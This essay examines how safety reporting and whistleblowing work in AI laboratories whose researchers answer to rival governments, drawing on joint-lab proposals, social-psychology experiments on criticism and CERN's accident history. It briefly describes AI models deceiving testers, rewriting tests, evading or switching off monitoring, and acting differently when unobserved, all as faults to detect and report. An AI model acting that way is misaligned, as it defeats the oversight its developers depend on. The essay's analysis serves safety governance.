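# Safety Culture and Whistleblowing in Laboratories Whose Researchers Answer to Rival Governments

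## The problem: a safety report that a rival can use

An alignment failure happens when an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursues something its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving its testers or evading the software that monitors it. Developers often learn of such a failure only because a staff member notices something odd and reports it to someone with the authority to act. If the laboratory competes with one in a rival country, or employs people from both countries, the report may also reach people who would be glad to see the developers fail. This gives researchers a reason to keep quiet even when their concerns are correct.

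In *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?*, published in The National Interest, Anthony De Luca-Baratta distinguishes two ways an AI system can go wrong. In specification gaming, the system follows the letter of its instructions without producing the result the programmer wanted. For example, a program rewarded for passing tests might rewrite the tests. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that matches the programmer's during training but diverges from it in use. Goal misgeneralisation is especially hard to catch before release because the system behaves well as long as its surroundings resemble its training.

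No instrument can determine whether a model has such a fault. Matt Sheehan (2026) observes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even the world's leading AI scientists do not know how to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful. A laboratory therefore relies on people's judgment. Someone reads the logs of a test, sees that the model behaved differently when it had reason to think nobody was watching, and decides whether to spend a week investigating or let it go. If the model has evaded its monitoring, some of the automatically collected evidence is also missing, and the laboratory depends even more on that person's curiosity.

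What happens next depends on the laboratory's safety culture, the shared habits that determine whether people look for faults, report them and act on them. Internal reporting means reporting a fault to someone inside the organisation who has the authority to act on it. In whistleblowing, an insider discloses danger or wrongdoing to someone inside or outside the organisation who can act on it, often against the wishes of superiors. The two overlap when, for example, an engineer bypasses a manager and reports a fault to the board.

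### What a rival gains from a report

A rival government can use a safety report to learn what the model can do, to attack or misuse it, to find out that its developers have slowed down, and to support propaganda or justify sanctions.

A safety report on a model's capabilities may help a rival develop them. If a researcher reports that a model found a flaw in its monitoring software and used it to evade monitoring, the report warns colleagues but also gives a rival evidence that such a skill is within reach. The testing method may be more useful to the rival than the finding. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a test that measures whether a system can help with offensive cyber operations. The same test could help train that ability into another system. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*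 (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) cites the instruction to "think step by step", which markedly improved language models' performance on many tasks. Testers use such prompts to see the most a model can do, and some developers have since added this one to their products' standing instructions. A report that lists the prompts used to draw out a dangerous ability may pass on a similar technique.

A safety report is useful to an engineer because it lets the engineer reproduce a fault, but this also creates a danger of attack. The report has to include the exact prompts, the tools the model had and the conditions under which it misbehaved. A hostile reader can use the same details to try to trigger the fault in a copy of the model that a bank or a ministry is using. Background material can also be sensitive. Bucknall and colleagues note that estimating the threat AI poses to a country's digital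 infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, which a joint study would reveal to the rival.

A serious fault may also halt a training run or postpone a release, and a rival who hears of it learns how much time it has to catch up. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that each side in a race will worry that caution could leave it behind. According to RAND, a technical lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. This harm is inferred from how races work, and neither source gives an example of a government that benefited from a disclosed pause.

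An example involving propaganda came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development on grounds of safety. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry complained of "fearmongering" within days, and that the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for the AI sector. Amodei had also argued for keeping American restrictions on chip sales to China, so Beijing was answering more than a safety warning. But the reaction does suggest how quickly a safety argument can be read as a move in the contest between the two countries. Safety reports could also influence sanctions. Sheehan warns Washington against any bargain in which China offers more safety work in return for looser chip controls, which implies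 that officials might well attempt one. When governments are already discussing safety and export controls together, anyone who wants tighter controls can cite a laboratory's admission that its model is dangerous.

Careful drafting can reduce these risks but not remove them. A limited report states that a fault exists, how serious it is and what it affects, but leaves out how to reproduce it. This keeps the instructions for an attack, and much of the technique, from a rival. It does little to hide a delay, and a propagandist needs only the headline. Engineers who receive the report also have to take the claim on trust or spend time rediscovering the fault themselves.

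### Nuclear locks and the rival's accident

But a rival's accident can hurt everyone. RAND's examples are AI-assisted biological weapons, crises that begin when an autonomous military system fails, and large accidents in AI systems embedded in the world economy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda drawn up by scientists from several regions, concludes that nations and companies have an interest in sharing certain safety information even when they see each other as competitors. It compares them with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for airline orders but collaborate on aviation safety.

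The usual precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so American officials had a selfish reason to help prevent one. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the exchange was possible because both sides saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation and the early locks were simple enough to explain without compromising secrets about the weapons. RAND also credits the history of dealings between American and Soviet specialists. The lack of such a history with China and Pakistan made it harder to share with them later.

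In Pakistan's case, American policymakers also feared that better control over its weapons would lead the country to keep them at higher readiness, raising the total risk. RAND applies this worry to AI by comparing safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which can encourage people to drive faster. An army is more willing to use a model that is more controllable. Sheehan's answer is to weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability in each case. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Sheehan thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The figures are only illustrative, and nobody can reliably measure either quantity, but this seems the right comparison to attempt.

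The analogy is weaker for whistleblowers than for diplomats. When the United States shared the lock, it gave away a device without having to admit that one of its own bombs had nearly gone off. An alignment report is much closer to such an admission, and it usually concerns the newest and most valuable thing the laboratory owns.

### What rivals can most safely share

Bucknall and colleagues examine whether cooperation in four areas of AI safety research would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other sensitive information, or give a malicious partner an opening to do harm. They judge two of the areas, shared protocols and the verification of claims about AI systems, to be less challenging than the others.

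Rivals can cooperate on verification with relatively little risk because it can be limited to confirming a claim both sides already know. An inspector might check how much computing power a developer used in a training run, and knowing how to do that doesn't teach anyone how to build a better model. The Open Skies Treaty is a comparable arrangement, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Some risk remains, since an inspector in a data centre may notice what security equipment is installed, and a partner who helps write the verification software could hide a backdoor in it and later feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

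Protocols are written statements of good practice. They are comparatively safe because they codify what all parties already know, and writing them doesn't require access to another country's model. The problems they raise are political, because states and companies both use standard-setting to advance their own interests.

The two harder areas are infrastructure and evaluations. A computing cluster bought for safety research can also train a dangerous system. Evaluations, which test what a model can do and how safely it behaves, may require partners to exchange the techniques that bring out a model's full ability, or to give each other access to their models. Bucknall and colleagues, who judge the risks by reasoning rather than experiment, do not rule out cooperation in either area and leave its benefits for others to study.

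Standards for reporting AI incidents fall under protocols, which are comparatively safe. RAND also considers incident reporting safer ground than technical exchange, and noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations already required some form of it. This is encouraging for efforts to agree on what counts as an incident and who should hear what about it, but less so for sharing the reports themselves. Protocols are safe because they contain only common knowledge, while a report of a new alignment failure is valuable because it contains something the other side does not know. By the reasoning of Bucknall and colleagues, a detailed report should carry risks much like those of sharing an evaluation.

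### Proposals for a joint laboratory

A joint laboratory is a research body funded or staffed by two or more rival states. None exists for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (September 2026) reported that the two leading AI powers had agreed to hold talks and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, which is the closest they have come to a joint laboratory.

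The boldest proposal comes from Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, who published it on the website Lawfare. They argue that a country that gives up nuclear missiles can spend the money on hospitals, but one that gives up advanced AI also loses the medicine and wealth it would bring, so neither side will disarm. But a model is computer code and costs almost nothing to copy. If the leader always shared its best model, neither country could win the race, so neither would need to compete. The obstacle is credibility, because either country could promise to share and secretly keep a better model.

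Goldstein and Salib propose making the shared laboratory the best in the world, so that each government knows it is at the frontier because it has access to the laboratory's products. They imagine a merger of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it. The laboratory would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version, and the two countries would split the computing power for running the models roughly equally. A private company would treat talk between the two groups of researchers as a leak, but here it would be part of the laboratory's purpose. Goldstein and Salib also expect such a laboratory to handle safety more responsibly, since neither side would have to skimp on it for fear of the other.

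The OpenSeek proposal does not discuss to whom a researcher would report a fault, and the project's design makes that question awkward. A flaw in the common base model would probably appear in both national versions. Both governments would therefore want it fixed, but each would also know of a weakness in systems the other was using. A researcher who told only one government would give it an advantage. The credibility problem also applies here, because a government that secretly kept a better model would have little reason to hurry the repair.

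Other proposals keep the rivals further apart. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a US-led public-private partnership limited to US allies. Adversaries might feel threatened by it, so it could become a main site for arms-control-style monitoring, perhaps with inspections and certainly with very high information security. Sheehan favours "AI safety in parallel", in which each country works on safety for its own reasons and the two exchange selected information about emerging threats and good practice.

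De Luca-Baratta proposes a compromise in which the United States and China would fund an international institute that does only alignment research. It would be modelled on the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) at Laxenburg, outside Vienna, which scientists from both sides of the Cold War shared. President Lyndon Johnson launched the idea in 1966. According to McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, twelve national member organisations founded the institute in 1972, with money and political support from their governments, to study problems common to advanced economies, such as pollution and traffic.

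Howard Raiffa, its first director, described in a 1992 talk how the founders made the institute work. It was formally non-governmental because the United States did not recognise East Germany and could not sign a treaty with it. The director was American and the chair of the council was Soviet. Western governments insisted that no country should send scientists without the director's approval, and after about six months of argument the Soviet side agreed to submit long lists for the institute to choose from. Most appointments lasted a year or two. The founders also avoided contentious subjects. They postponed population research, and in 1974 the council turned down a summer project on the law of the sea as too political.

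De Luca-Baratta writes that espionage never became a major problem at IIASA because the institute did no secret research. American officials claimed otherwise. In the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Withdrawal from IIASA* (1981), the foundation's director attributed the end of support after 1982 to tight budgets and other priorities. By the time of the U.S. State Department's *NSC Review of NSF Grant* (1986), officials explaining the president's decision also cited "Soviet intelligence and technology transfer abuses" alongside budgets. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows called the charge that the institute sheltered spies "laughable", since it studied subjects such as acid rain. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *International Institute of Applied Systems Analysis* records that the academy took over the American membership and raised private money for it over the next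 decade.

The memos show that suspicion of spying was enough to serve as an official reason for leaving an institute whose research was open, though they do not establish whether there were any spies. A frontier AI laboratory would hold secrets worth stealing, including its safety reports.

### Who employs the researcher

A researcher in such a laboratory may owe duties to two bodies that can demand opposite things. The severity of the conflict depends largely on who pays the researcher's salary and who decides on their next job.

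A secondee works in one organisation but is employed, paid or promoted by another, often a home government or institute. A Soviet scientist who was chosen from an official list to come to Laxenburg and expected to go home in two years was in much the same position, whatever the contract said. An international civil servant works for an intergovernmental body and has promised to take no instructions from any government, a promise that is easier to keep in a lifelong career than on a short contract. A foreign national in a private firm has an ordinary employer and has made no such promise, but holds a passport from one country and needs permission to live in another. Either government can apply pressure without the firm's knowledge.

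The three also have different legal options if they lose their jobs for reporting a fault. The foreign national in a private firm can use the courts and whistleblower laws of the country where the firm operates, for whatever protection those give. Staff of intergovernmental organisations usually cannot, because these bodies are immune from national courts. The immunity is meant to stop any one country's judges from putting pressure on an organisation that belongs to many. The ILO (2015), the United Nations agency for labour standards, describes it as an essential guarantee of its independence and says its own officials therefore cannot take labour disputes to a national court.

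Organisations therefore provide a tribunal instead. Many use the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which began in 1927 under the League of Nations and now serves about sixty bodies. UIA's *Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO Tribunal)* lists CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as a member. International Law Observer's *Respondent Organizations*, a list of bodies that have answered complaints there, includes the fusion project ITER and the chemical weapons inspectorate, the OPCW.

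The tribunal's remit is narrow. Under the *Statute of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*, it hears complaints that an organisation has broken an official's terms of appointment or its own staff regulations. If a joint laboratory dismissed a researcher who had warned about a model, the researcher could argue there that the dismissal broke the rules. The judges would have no mandate to order an inquiry into the model, so the researcher could win the case without the fault being fixed. A secondee might not be able to bring a case at all, since someone whose contract is with a ministry or an institute at home may have no terms of appointment with the laboratory to enforce.

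## Experiments on criticising one's own group in front of outsiders

A tribunal can protect researchers only after they have spoken up. Whether they do depends partly on how colleagues treat members who criticise the group, and on whether the people who notice faults are inclined to mention them. Social psychologists have studied both questions in experiments for more than twenty years. The criticism usually concerns a nation or a religion rather than a machine, and most participants only read about it. Still, experimenters can change the critic or the audience while keeping the wording the same, which is not possible in real laboratory cases.

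### The insider's advantage

People take criticism of their group better from a fellow member than from an outsider, a difference psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect. In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) gave Australians a script in which a speaker, presented as either an Australian or a foreigner, made negative or positive comments about Australia. Participants tolerated a compatriot's criticism surprisingly well but reacted defensively to a foreigner's. The same pattern appeared when the group was university students. A further experiment suggested that this was because listeners considered an insider's criticism more legitimate and more constructive.

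The difference between how people react to criticism of their country from a compatriot and from a foreigner is fairly small. *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures* (Thürmer, McCrea and Beck, 2025) measured it among 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each participant read four short comments that described the people of some country as difficult to work with. Two of the comments were about the participant's own country, and the software attributed one of these to a compatriot and the other to a foreigner. Participants rated each comment and then decided how many tickets the commenter deserved in a lottery for about fifty US dollars. They received five tickets plus half the number they awarded, so punishing a commenter reduced their own chances of winning.

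In all three countries, participants found criticism of their own nation less constructive when a foreigner made it, with an effect size of 0.32. (This is the difference between two averages divided by how much the answers vary; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) Participants were also slightly more willing to give up lottery tickets to punish a foreign critic, with an effect size of 0.20. Most of the variation in their responses had other causes. How strongly they identified with their country made no reliable difference.

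Chinese participants reacted most strongly, with an effect on the tickets of 0.28, compared with 0.17 in Canada and 0.11 in Japan. A programming error showed the Chinese participants cents instead of tickets in three of the four rounds, although the fourth round gave consistent results. None of the people presented as foreigners was American, so these figures do not measure how Chinese listeners react to criticism from the United States.

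A joint laboratory would resemble a merged company more than a conversation between strangers from different countries. Liang, Ullrich and colleagues (2021), in *The intergroup sensitivity effect in mergers and acquisitions*, asked 452 people to imagine that they had worked for five years at a retailer called Sun Group, which had just bought the smaller Moon Group. During a coffee break, a colleague named Alex complained about Sun Group's culture, leadership and physical environment. On a five-point scale, participants rated the complaint's legitimacy at 3.66 when Alex came from Sun Group and 2.90 when he or she came from Moon Group, an effect size of 0.78. They also reacted more negatively when the complaint came from Moon Group (3.49, against 2.71 for Sun Group).

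Participants did regard the Alex from Moon Group as a member of their organisation, rating Alex's membership at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 4.50 for the Alex from Sun Group. That slight difference was enough to affect their reactions. In a second experiment, with 587 people, some participants read that their company had bought Moon Group in order to learn from it. Liang and colleagues found no sign that this made them more receptive to its staff, although it should have. The gap in negative reactions was smaller this time, with an effect size of 0.28. The merged laboratory that Goldstein and Salib imagine would start with both this kind of division and a national one.

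Outsiders can soften the reaction to their criticism to some extent. Reviewing earlier work, Liang and colleagues report that critics do better when they describe concrete behaviour ("Italians talk loudly") instead of a general trait ("Italians are noisy"), praise the group for something else, or admit that their own group has a similar problem. Ireland, Turner and colleagues later tested praise and self-criticism in *They Have a Point*, with 827 Americans who read criticism of their own racial group. Praise reduced the gap for European and Latino Americans but not for African Americans, and self-criticism didn't reduce it for any of the three.

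Liang and colleagues also cite a study in which strong arguments failed to overcome resistance to criticism from outsiders. A well-documented alignment report may therefore still be poorly received if its author comes from the rival country.

### When outsiders are listening

Insiders can lose goodwill by criticising their group in front of outsiders. *Keeping it in-house* (Hornsey, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments comparing insiders who did this with insiders who criticised the group among its own members. Participants considered outsiders a less appropriate audience and thought that critics who addressed them did the group more damage. They also felt more negatively about these critics and rated their personalities less favourably.

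In the third experiment, the effect of criticising the group in front of outsiders depended on how attached members were to it. Moderately attached members agreed less with the criticism, and felt less friendly towards the critic, when the critic had spoken to outsiders. Strongly attached members agreed just as much whether or not the critic had spoken to outsiders, and felt friendlier towards the critic who had. Perhaps they took the criticism as a sign of courage or of concern for the group, though this is a guess. If the same holds in a laboratory, the colleagues most attached to it may be a whistleblower's best allies.

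Elder, Sutton and Douglas (2005), in *Keeping it to Ourselves*, found that the size of the audience matters too. In their first experiment, insiders had their usual advantage over outsiders when the criticism was private, but lost it when it was clear that a large public would hear. Their second experiment used only insiders and varied the size and make-up of the audience. Participants were more sensitive to the criticism, and thought less of the speaker, when the audience came from another group. Colleagues who would have listened to an engineer in a meeting may therefore not listen if the engineer goes to the press.

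In *Responding to Group-Directed Criticism*, Ma (2019) showed 457 US citizens a social media post criticising Americans. The author was either "James Smith", an American, or "Zhang Wei", who was Chinese, and he had posted it either in a closed Facebook group with mostly American members or to a Chinese audience on the social network Sina Weibo. The post complained either that Americans are obsessed with guns, which earlier participants had rated as relatively accurate, or that they have no culture, which earlier participants had rated as inaccurate.

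The critic's nationality had no effect, contrary to most of the research above. One of several possible explanations Ma offers is that Americans thought neither criticism applied to China, so a Chinese critic may have seemed qualified to make either one. If so, a laboratory might listen to a rival's warning about a fault that the rival's own models do not have. Participants did find the critic less constructive when the post was inaccurate. This is more encouraging for engineers than the study in which strong arguments made no difference.

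The audience also mattered, as participants felt a greater threat to their country's image when the post appeared on Weibo. The more strongly they felt this, the less constructive they found the critic, but the more they agreed with the criticism and intended to act on it. The links with agreement and intention were weak, with standardised coefficients of 0.16 each, and Ma inferred them from a statistical model of people's answers without manipulating the feeling directly. Even so, those links suggest that embarrassment in front of a rival may lead a group to fix a fault even if it resents the person who exposed it.

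### Conflict and suspicion

Most of these experiments did not mention hostility between the groups. Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois (2010) introduced it in *United we stand*. Half of the Muslim Indonesian participants first read an article about intense conflict between Muslims and Christians in Indonesia, and the other half read something neutral. They then read an extract from an interview in which either a Muslim or a Christian criticised Muslims. Those who had read about the conflict were more negative about the Muslim critic and that critic's comments, enough to eliminate the insider's advantage. But the reminder of conflict did not change how far participants agreed with the message or what they thought of the critic's motives.

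Adelman and Dasgupta (2018), in *Effect of Threat and Social Identity on Reactions to Ingroup Criticism*, also found that threat removed the insider's advantage over an outsider, but they give a different reason. In their experiments, people who felt that their group was under threat became more suspicious of the insider's motives.

The difference matters because a manager who resents a researcher for raising a problem at a bad moment may still read the logs and repair the model, while one who suspects the researcher of helping the other side has a reason to distrust the logs too. Neither paper shows which reaction is more common. Suspicion should do less harm where the manager can rerun the test without relying on the researcher, but this is harder if the model behaves differently when observed.

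Adelman and Dasgupta also found that reminding participants of the importance of dissent and free speech made criticism more persuasive, even though the threat remained high. A laboratory could easily give the same reminder, for instance at the start of safety meetings. It is unclear whether the effect would last through months of real tension between governments.

### Who speaks up

Loyalty to a group can lead someone who notices a fault either to keep quiet or to report it. The psychologist Dominic Packer concluded in *Avoiding groupthink* (2009) that weakly committed members stay silent about a group's problems, while strongly committed members speak up. Committed members usually conform more, but Packer argues that they do so only until they come to believe that one of the group's norms is harming it.

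Packer and Chasteen (2010), in *Loyal Deviance*, tested the idea in four studies. In the first, people recalled disagreements within their groups, and the strongly committed ones said they had spoken up for the group's sake. Two of the others were experiments, in which strongly committed members were willing to dissent after thinking about how a norm could harm the group, but not after thinking about how it could harm individuals. By this logic, a laboratory that wants internal reports should present an alignment failure as a danger to the laboratory itself.

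However, Packer concluded in a later paper, *On not airing our dirty laundry*, that "intergroup contexts suppress ingroup criticism among strongly identified group members". The people whose private criticism would be most useful to a safety team may therefore be the ones who fall silent when a rival group is present. This is hard to reconcile with the 2005 experiment in which strongly attached members felt friendlier towards a critic who had spoken to outsiders. They may admire such criticism from others but hesitate to voice it themselves.

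Ashokkumar and colleagues (2019) studied how members of political parties respond to another member's wrongdoing. When the wrongdoing was still private, participants were reluctant to report it publicly, presumably to protect the party's reputation. Those who felt at one with the party were more reluctant, as were those to whom the experimenters had assigned a position of responsibility in it. Some of the most devoted were willing to contemplate tampering with incriminating evidence, whether or not the wrongdoing was already public, although this does not show that they would actually do it. The results give a reason not to leave the decision to report outside the organisation solely to its senior staff.

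Whistleblowing adds a moral conflict to these social pressures. Drawing on research by Waytz and colleagues, *The Whistleblower's Dilemma in Young Children* (2018) describes it as a conflict between loyalty and other principles such as fairness. The two conflict because loyalty requires favouring one's own group and fairness requires treating everyone equally.

In a joint laboratory the conflict is more complicated, because a researcher may be loyal to two groups. Suppose a Chinese secondee finds that a shared model deceives its testers. Loyalty to the laboratory would lead them to tell the director, but loyalty to their home government might lead them to tell Beijing first. A researcher moved mainly by fairness would want everyone who uses the model to know. Stronger loyalty might therefore lead a researcher either to stay silent or to tell only one side.

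Moral concern seems to affect what people do. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (2026), a review of research on the finance industry, cites evidence that it predicts decisions to blow the whistle even after controlling for the organisation and the situation. The organisation also matters. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (2021), a systematic review of research on whistleblowing intentions, reports that five studies linked a highly ethical working climate to greater willingness to report. Employees were less likely to report where others expected them to stay silent. The review also cites a finding that people in highly regulated organisations were much more likely to blow the whistle than others. This gives some support to giving an outside regulator power over a laboratory, though regulated organisations may differ in many other ways.

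### What the outsiders make of it

Saguy and Halperin's *Exposure to Outgroup Members Criticizing Their Own Group Facilitates Intergroup Openness* (2014) reports four experiments with Israeli Jews. Participants who heard a Palestinian criticise Palestinians became more open to the Palestinian perspective on the conflict than participants who did not. It made no difference whether the criticism concerned the conflict. Listeners took it as evidence that Palestinians were open-minded, which gave them more hope about future relations. The effect was stronger among people who believed that groups can change. Groups often expect a worse reaction, assuming that an opponent will exploit any admission of fault.

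A laboratory that admits to a fault might earn some trust from a rival in the same way. However, a rival that becomes more open to the laboratory's point of view might still exploit its secrets. The participants were also ordinary members of the public, who were not trying to write propaganda or attack an AI model. Chinese state media were much less receptive to Dario Amodei's call for slower AI development.

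Third parties may not be neutral judges of such exchanges either. Thürmer and colleagues also asked participants about criticism of a country other than their own. Canadian and Japanese participants were harsher on critics from outside that country than on critics from within it, and gave up lottery tickets to punish them. Chinese participants found outsiders' criticism less constructive and more threatening, but did not punish the critics.

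Adelman and Verkuyten (2020), in *Rules of engagement*, likewise argue that a general norm favours criticism from within a group. They add that their results, which concern the public debate about refugees, may partly reflect a separate reluctance to criticise weak groups. If the norm is general, staff from neutral countries might also discount an American's warning about a Chinese model, or a Chinese researcher's warning about an American one.

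### From questionnaires to laboratories

One reason to be careful in applying these findings to AI researchers is that most of the experiments measure what people think of a critic, not whether anyone decides to report a fault or whether the fault gets fixed. Ireland and colleagues found that the critic's group made no difference to people's willingness to correct the behaviour. In the Indonesian study, conflict hurt the critic's reception but did not reduce agreement. Together, these results suggest that an organisation can treat a critic badly and still act on the criticism.

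The stakes were also tiny. A participant who punished a foreign commenter gave up a few lottery tickets, while a researcher who reports a fault may lose a job or a visa. Fear of such losses could make silence far more common in laboratories than the experiments imply. But professional duty and a legal obligation to report, neither of which applied to the participants, could make it less common. It is therefore hard to say whether the experiments overestimate or underestimate silence.

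The messages used in these experiments are a further problem. Adelman and Verkuyten note that participants in their research mostly disagreed with the criticism, and that much of the literature uses messages that lack nuance. "Americans are obsessed with guns" is a judgment on a whole people, whereas a report that a model switched off its monitoring in four test runs out of fifty is a checkable claim about a machine. Listeners should find it easier to separate such a claim from the person making it, unless they take national pride in the model.

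The effect could also weaken as colleagues get to know one another. Liang and colleagues describe research in which a newcomer's criticism of an organisation met more resistance than an old-timer's, because listeners doubted that the newcomer cared about it. Time spent in a joint laboratory might therefore make colleagues more willing to listen to a foreign researcher's criticism. A secondee on a contract of a year or two, like most of the scientists at IIASA, would have little chance to benefit.

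The artificiality of the experiments is useful because nobody could have used a complaint about the culture at Sun Group the way a rival can use a safety report. Participants still resented hearing the complaint from the wrong person. A limited safety report therefore gives a rival less to use, but it probably won't reduce the resentment much.

### Predictions for real institutions

With those cautions, the research yields some predictions that the record of real institutions can bear out or refute.

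1. Staff will report faults more freely among themselves than in meetings that include a rival's officials, and the difference will be greatest among the most committed. Staff who speak just as frankly in both settings would count against this.
2. Experts will give a finding less weight when it comes from the other country, even if they can see the same evidence. The leak on the International Space Station, which two national agencies had to deal with together, is a place to check.
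3. When relations between member states worsen, colleagues will start to treat an internal critic like an outsider. If Adelman and Dasgupta are right, they will argue about the critic's motives as well as the evidence. The Douma dispute at the chemical weapons inspectorate, where inspectors dissented while rival states looked on, offers a test.
4. How an institution treats the person who reports a fault will be a poor guide to whether it repairs the fault.
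5. Managers will admit to a fault more readily once outsiders already know about it, since they no longer have a secret to protect. This extends the study of political parties further than its results strictly allow.
6. An institution that admits its own faults will sometimes find its rival more cooperative afterwards. The evidence for this comes from a single conflict, and it is the least secure of the six.

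Silence on its own would be weak evidence for the first prediction, because secrecy laws and fear of dismissal also keep people quiet. Cases where the rules allowed staff to speak in front of the rival and their jobs were safe would be better evidence. If staff still held back, loyalty is a plausible reason. If they spoke freely, rules and job security may matter more than loyalty.

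## CERN: open research among rival states

Staff at CERN in Geneva can speak freely in front of colleagues from rival states. The laboratory's rules require openness, and scientists from hostile countries have worked together there for decades. CERN formalised its collaboration with Russian institutes in 1967, during the Cold War.

CERN's founding treaty removes much of what a rival government could gain from a safety report. Article II of the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* states that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish its experimental and theoretical results or otherwise make them generally available. A physicist who reports a fault in a detector therefore reveals little that a rival could not soon read in a journal, and the fault has no obvious military use. The convention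 does not stop a rival from learning of a delay or using the report as propaganda. CERN had a delay and considerable embarrassment in 2008.

### The magnet accident of 2008

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is an underground ring of superconducting magnets that steers beams of particles into one another. Engineers sent the first beam around it on 10 September 2008. By then, they had tested seven of the ring's eight sectors at the current needed for a beam energy of 5 TeV, but sector 3-4 only up to 4 TeV, project leader Lyn Evans told a CERN committee that November (*LHC Status Report*, 2008). On 19 September, a connection between two magnets failed as engineers raised the current in sector 3-4.

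A superconducting cable carries a very large current without heating up, as long as no part of the circuit has any resistance. This connection had a little resistance and probably melted as the current rose. The resulting damage released a large amount of helium, the magnets' coolant, into the tunnel.

The next day CERN (2008) announced the leak, named a faulty electrical connection as the most likely cause and warned that the machine would not run for at least two months, because engineers had to warm the sector before they could repair it. CERN published an interim analysis less than four weeks after the accident. A fuller report, CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), came out on 5 December, after engineers had opened the connections between the magnets. According to CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009), this report confirmed that a small zone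 of resistance was the probable cause.

Physics World reported that CERN would have to repair up to 29 magnets. CERN also installed electronics to detect slight resistance in the connections and added valves to let helium escape. It restarted the collider in November 2009, months later than planned. The collider ran at about half its design energy until a long shutdown in 2013 and 2014, when engineers rebuilt the connections.

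CERN published quickly and in detail, even though the news was useful to a competitor. Physicists at the Tevatron, an American collider near Chicago, were also looking for the Higgs boson and now had more time to find it. But CERN could hardly have kept quiet about an accident that stopped the machine nine days after a heavily publicised start. Physics World says it was the first to report the accident. This fits the prediction that managers admit faults more readily once outsiders know, although CERN might have been just as open without the press.

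CERN was also quick to reassure people. Its statement of 20 September, issued when the investigation had barely begun, said that nobody had been at risk at any time. In October CERN added that the safety systems had performed as expected, and its director-general, Robert Aymar, called the accident "unforeseen". Prompt publication after the accident doesn't show whether an engineer with doubts about the connections would have felt able to raise them beforehand.

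### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration announced that neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, had travelled faster than light. CERN produced the neutrinos, and OPERA timed their arrival at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The result contradicted special relativity, and most physicists suspected a mistake.

There were two errors. A badly attached fibre-optic cable made the neutrinos seem to arrive early, and the experiment's master clock ran slightly fast. Reich, in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, reports that the team raised both possibilities in February 2012, heard analyses confirming them on 28 March and posted the analyses publicly two days later. The physicist Matt Strassler (2012), in *OPERA’s Timing Issue Confirmed?*, credits another experiment, LVD, with helping to trace the fault.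 The press may again have reported the problem before the scientists did. A summary on the website of EPFL, a Swiss university, says that OPERA first confirmed the errors after the news service ScienceInsider had reported them.

By then the collaboration was quarrelling. Gizmodo, citing Science, reported that 16 of its 29 group leaders backed a motion of no confidence in the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. An unnamed member said that many colleagues disliked how the two had handled the announcement. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group, told Physics World that the motion won 55 percent of the vote, short of the 67 percent it needed. Ereditato resigned anyway, and Autiero soon followed. *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* (Commissariat, 2012) reports that Autiero felt tensions had always existed within OPERA and that media attention had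 made them worse.

The leaders in this dispute lost their positions, while their critics apparently kept theirs. This was possible because OPERA is a federation of groups from separate institutes, which, unlike a company's employees, can vote on their leaders. However, Ereditato and Autiero had published a puzzling result with the stated aim of inviting scrutiny, and they lost their posts once the scrutiny succeeded. Their colleagues may have objected only to how the result was announced, but a researcher with an odd finding might still conclude that it is safer to wait before publishing.

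Physicists could settle the question by repeating the measurement, without having to decide whom to trust. ICARUS, another experiment at Gran Sasso, had already found neutrinos travelling at about the speed of light, and four experiments there, including OPERA, were due to measure their speed again with a new beam from CERN. A laboratory that keeps its model secret cannot invite other laboratories to check a disputed result in this way. No account of the quarrel suggests that it followed national lines, so the episode is better evidence of how candid researchers are when embarrassed than of how candid they are when their governments are rivals.

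### The break with Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia worked at CERN, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). Two weeks later, CERN suspended Russia's observer status.

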